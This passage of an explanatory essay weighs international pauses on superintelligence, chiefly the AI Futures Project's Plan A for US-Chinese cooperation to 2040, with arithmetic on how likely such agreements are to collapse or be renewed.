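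Neither condition comes with a way to measure it. Somebody would have to decide which scientists count and how many may disagree. The United States and Britain have opinion polls on limiting AI, but Finke notes that most countries have little data. He also suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about the main risks and the best remedies, though he expects many contradictory answers for now.

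A demanding condition for ending a postponement could turn it into a permanent ban without anyone intending it. If nobody can ever control superintelligence, as Aguirre suspects, an honest scientific consensus that it is safe will never form. The agreement could then never end lawfully, though it could still end if a party broke it or the parties grew tired of maintaining it.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project proposes a target date of 2040. In its Plan A, a detailed scenario published in July 2026, American and Chinese cooperation delays superintelligence from 2030 until then. The project's *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the six people who wrote the plan think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

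In the early 2030s, the two countries jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities, then pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, explains the choice in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks AI at this level is still weak enough to control but strong enough to transform the economy and help with safety research. He doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade on their own, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could do it in a few years.

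Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed some of the plan's text, gives four reasons in *Introducing Plan A* for finishing within a decade or two. These are his own opinions rather than the project's.

1. The agreement will probably fall apart if it lasts too long, as arms treaties have done.
2. A country might have hidden chips. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of them, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
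3. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so anyone might eventually be able to train dangerous AI on a few hidden computers.
4. The world remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers that AI might reduce.

All four are reasons to worry about waiting, but none shows that superintelligence will be safe by 2040, so 2040 works better as a target than as an expiry date. In 80,000 Hours' summary, the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. A review of the plan, *plan a by ai 2040*, likewise argues that the pace should change as people learn how difficult alignment is.

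Whether to wait past the target depends on how likely the agreement is to collapse. Suppose a planned restart carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe after ten years and a 5 per cent risk after twenty, while a restart after a collapse carries a 50 per cent risk. If the agreement has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, waiting the second decade lowers the total risk from 10 per cent to 9.3 per cent. If the chance is 2 per cent a year, waiting raises the risk to 13.2 per cent. Waiting lowers the risk only if the yearly chance of collapse is below about 1.2 per cent, so even a fairly small chance of collapse can justify an earlier restart.

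Alexander would lower the risk of collapse by giving trusted AI systems control over nuclear weapons and other means of breaking the peace, while people kept making policy. He thinks it would then be acceptable to wait until 2100 if the systems said they needed that long. The longer halt would rely on AI guardians of roughly human level, so people would have to be very sure of these guardians before they could safely wait for proof about more powerful systems.

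Kokotajlo, too, objects to a complete shutdown mainly because he thinks it would probably not last, and progress would resume at full speed when it failed. He told 80,000 Hours that he might change his mind if a shutdown turned out to be more feasible and stable than Plan A. He and his colleagues give something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does.

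### Who decides that it is safe?

Governments may disagree about whether it is time to end the postponement. Kokotajlo considers a case in which the United States announces that it can build superintelligence safely and starts doing so, while other countries remain unconvinced. Plan A would let them respond by destroying chips installed since the agreement began. Each side could hold switches that disable the other's chips, or they could build their data centres in third countries, for example, American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

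This gives the doubters a veto, but destroying the chips would also wreck their economies. Kokotajlo accepts that they might not dare to use it if a catastrophe seemed possible but unlikely. The restart would then go ahead because nobody was frightened enough to stop it, which is a much weaker condition than scientific consensus.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the pause would become unstable. Companies would have to publish new algorithms, including those that regulators considered too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the pause could adopt all of them at once, run them on the accumulated chips, and perhaps have superintelligence within a week. The number of companies and countries able to do this would also grow through the 2030s.

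Destroying the new chips would remove much of this danger, but only if governments acted in time. The researcher Tom Davidson has suggested restricting new data centres instead and letting algorithms improve. If that agreement collapsed, developers would need time to build more chips. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's proposal a reasonable alternative, but he prefers to limit algorithms because people can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm.

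### Could renewals add up to permanence?

Governments that would never sign a permanent ban might still create one by renewing a temporary ban again and again. Suppose an agreement runs for five years at a time and each renewal has a 95 per cent chance of success. To continue beyond a century, it must survive 20 renewals, and the chance of that is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

This is about the same as a constant hazard of 1 per cent a year.

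| Chance of each renewal | Continues past 50 years | Past 100 years | Past 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | almost 0 |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 82% |

The rule for renewal can matter as much as how strongly governments support the ban. Suppose the ban comes up for renewal 20 times in a century, and each time the United States and China each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wanting to stop. If both must agree to renew, the ban has a 13 per cent chance of lasting past the century. If it continues unless both agree to end it, the chance is 95 per cent. The 95 per cent figure is optimistic because a government that wanted to stop and couldn't might withdraw or cheat.

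Renewals could also become easier as the ban became normal. If the chance of failure started at 5 per cent and fell by a tenth with each renewal, the ban would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting for ever. But as safety research came closer to making superintelligence safe, the case for another renewal would weaken, and under any of these plans success would end the ban.

A single gap between agreements could also end a postponement. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty expired in December 2009, and its replacement, New START, took effect 14 months later. The United States and Russia extended New START once, for five years, and it expired in 2026. The 14-month gap did little harm because neither country could transform its arsenal in that time. In Gan's scenario, a leading AI developer could use a gap of that length to complete the work that a one-year pause had interrupted.
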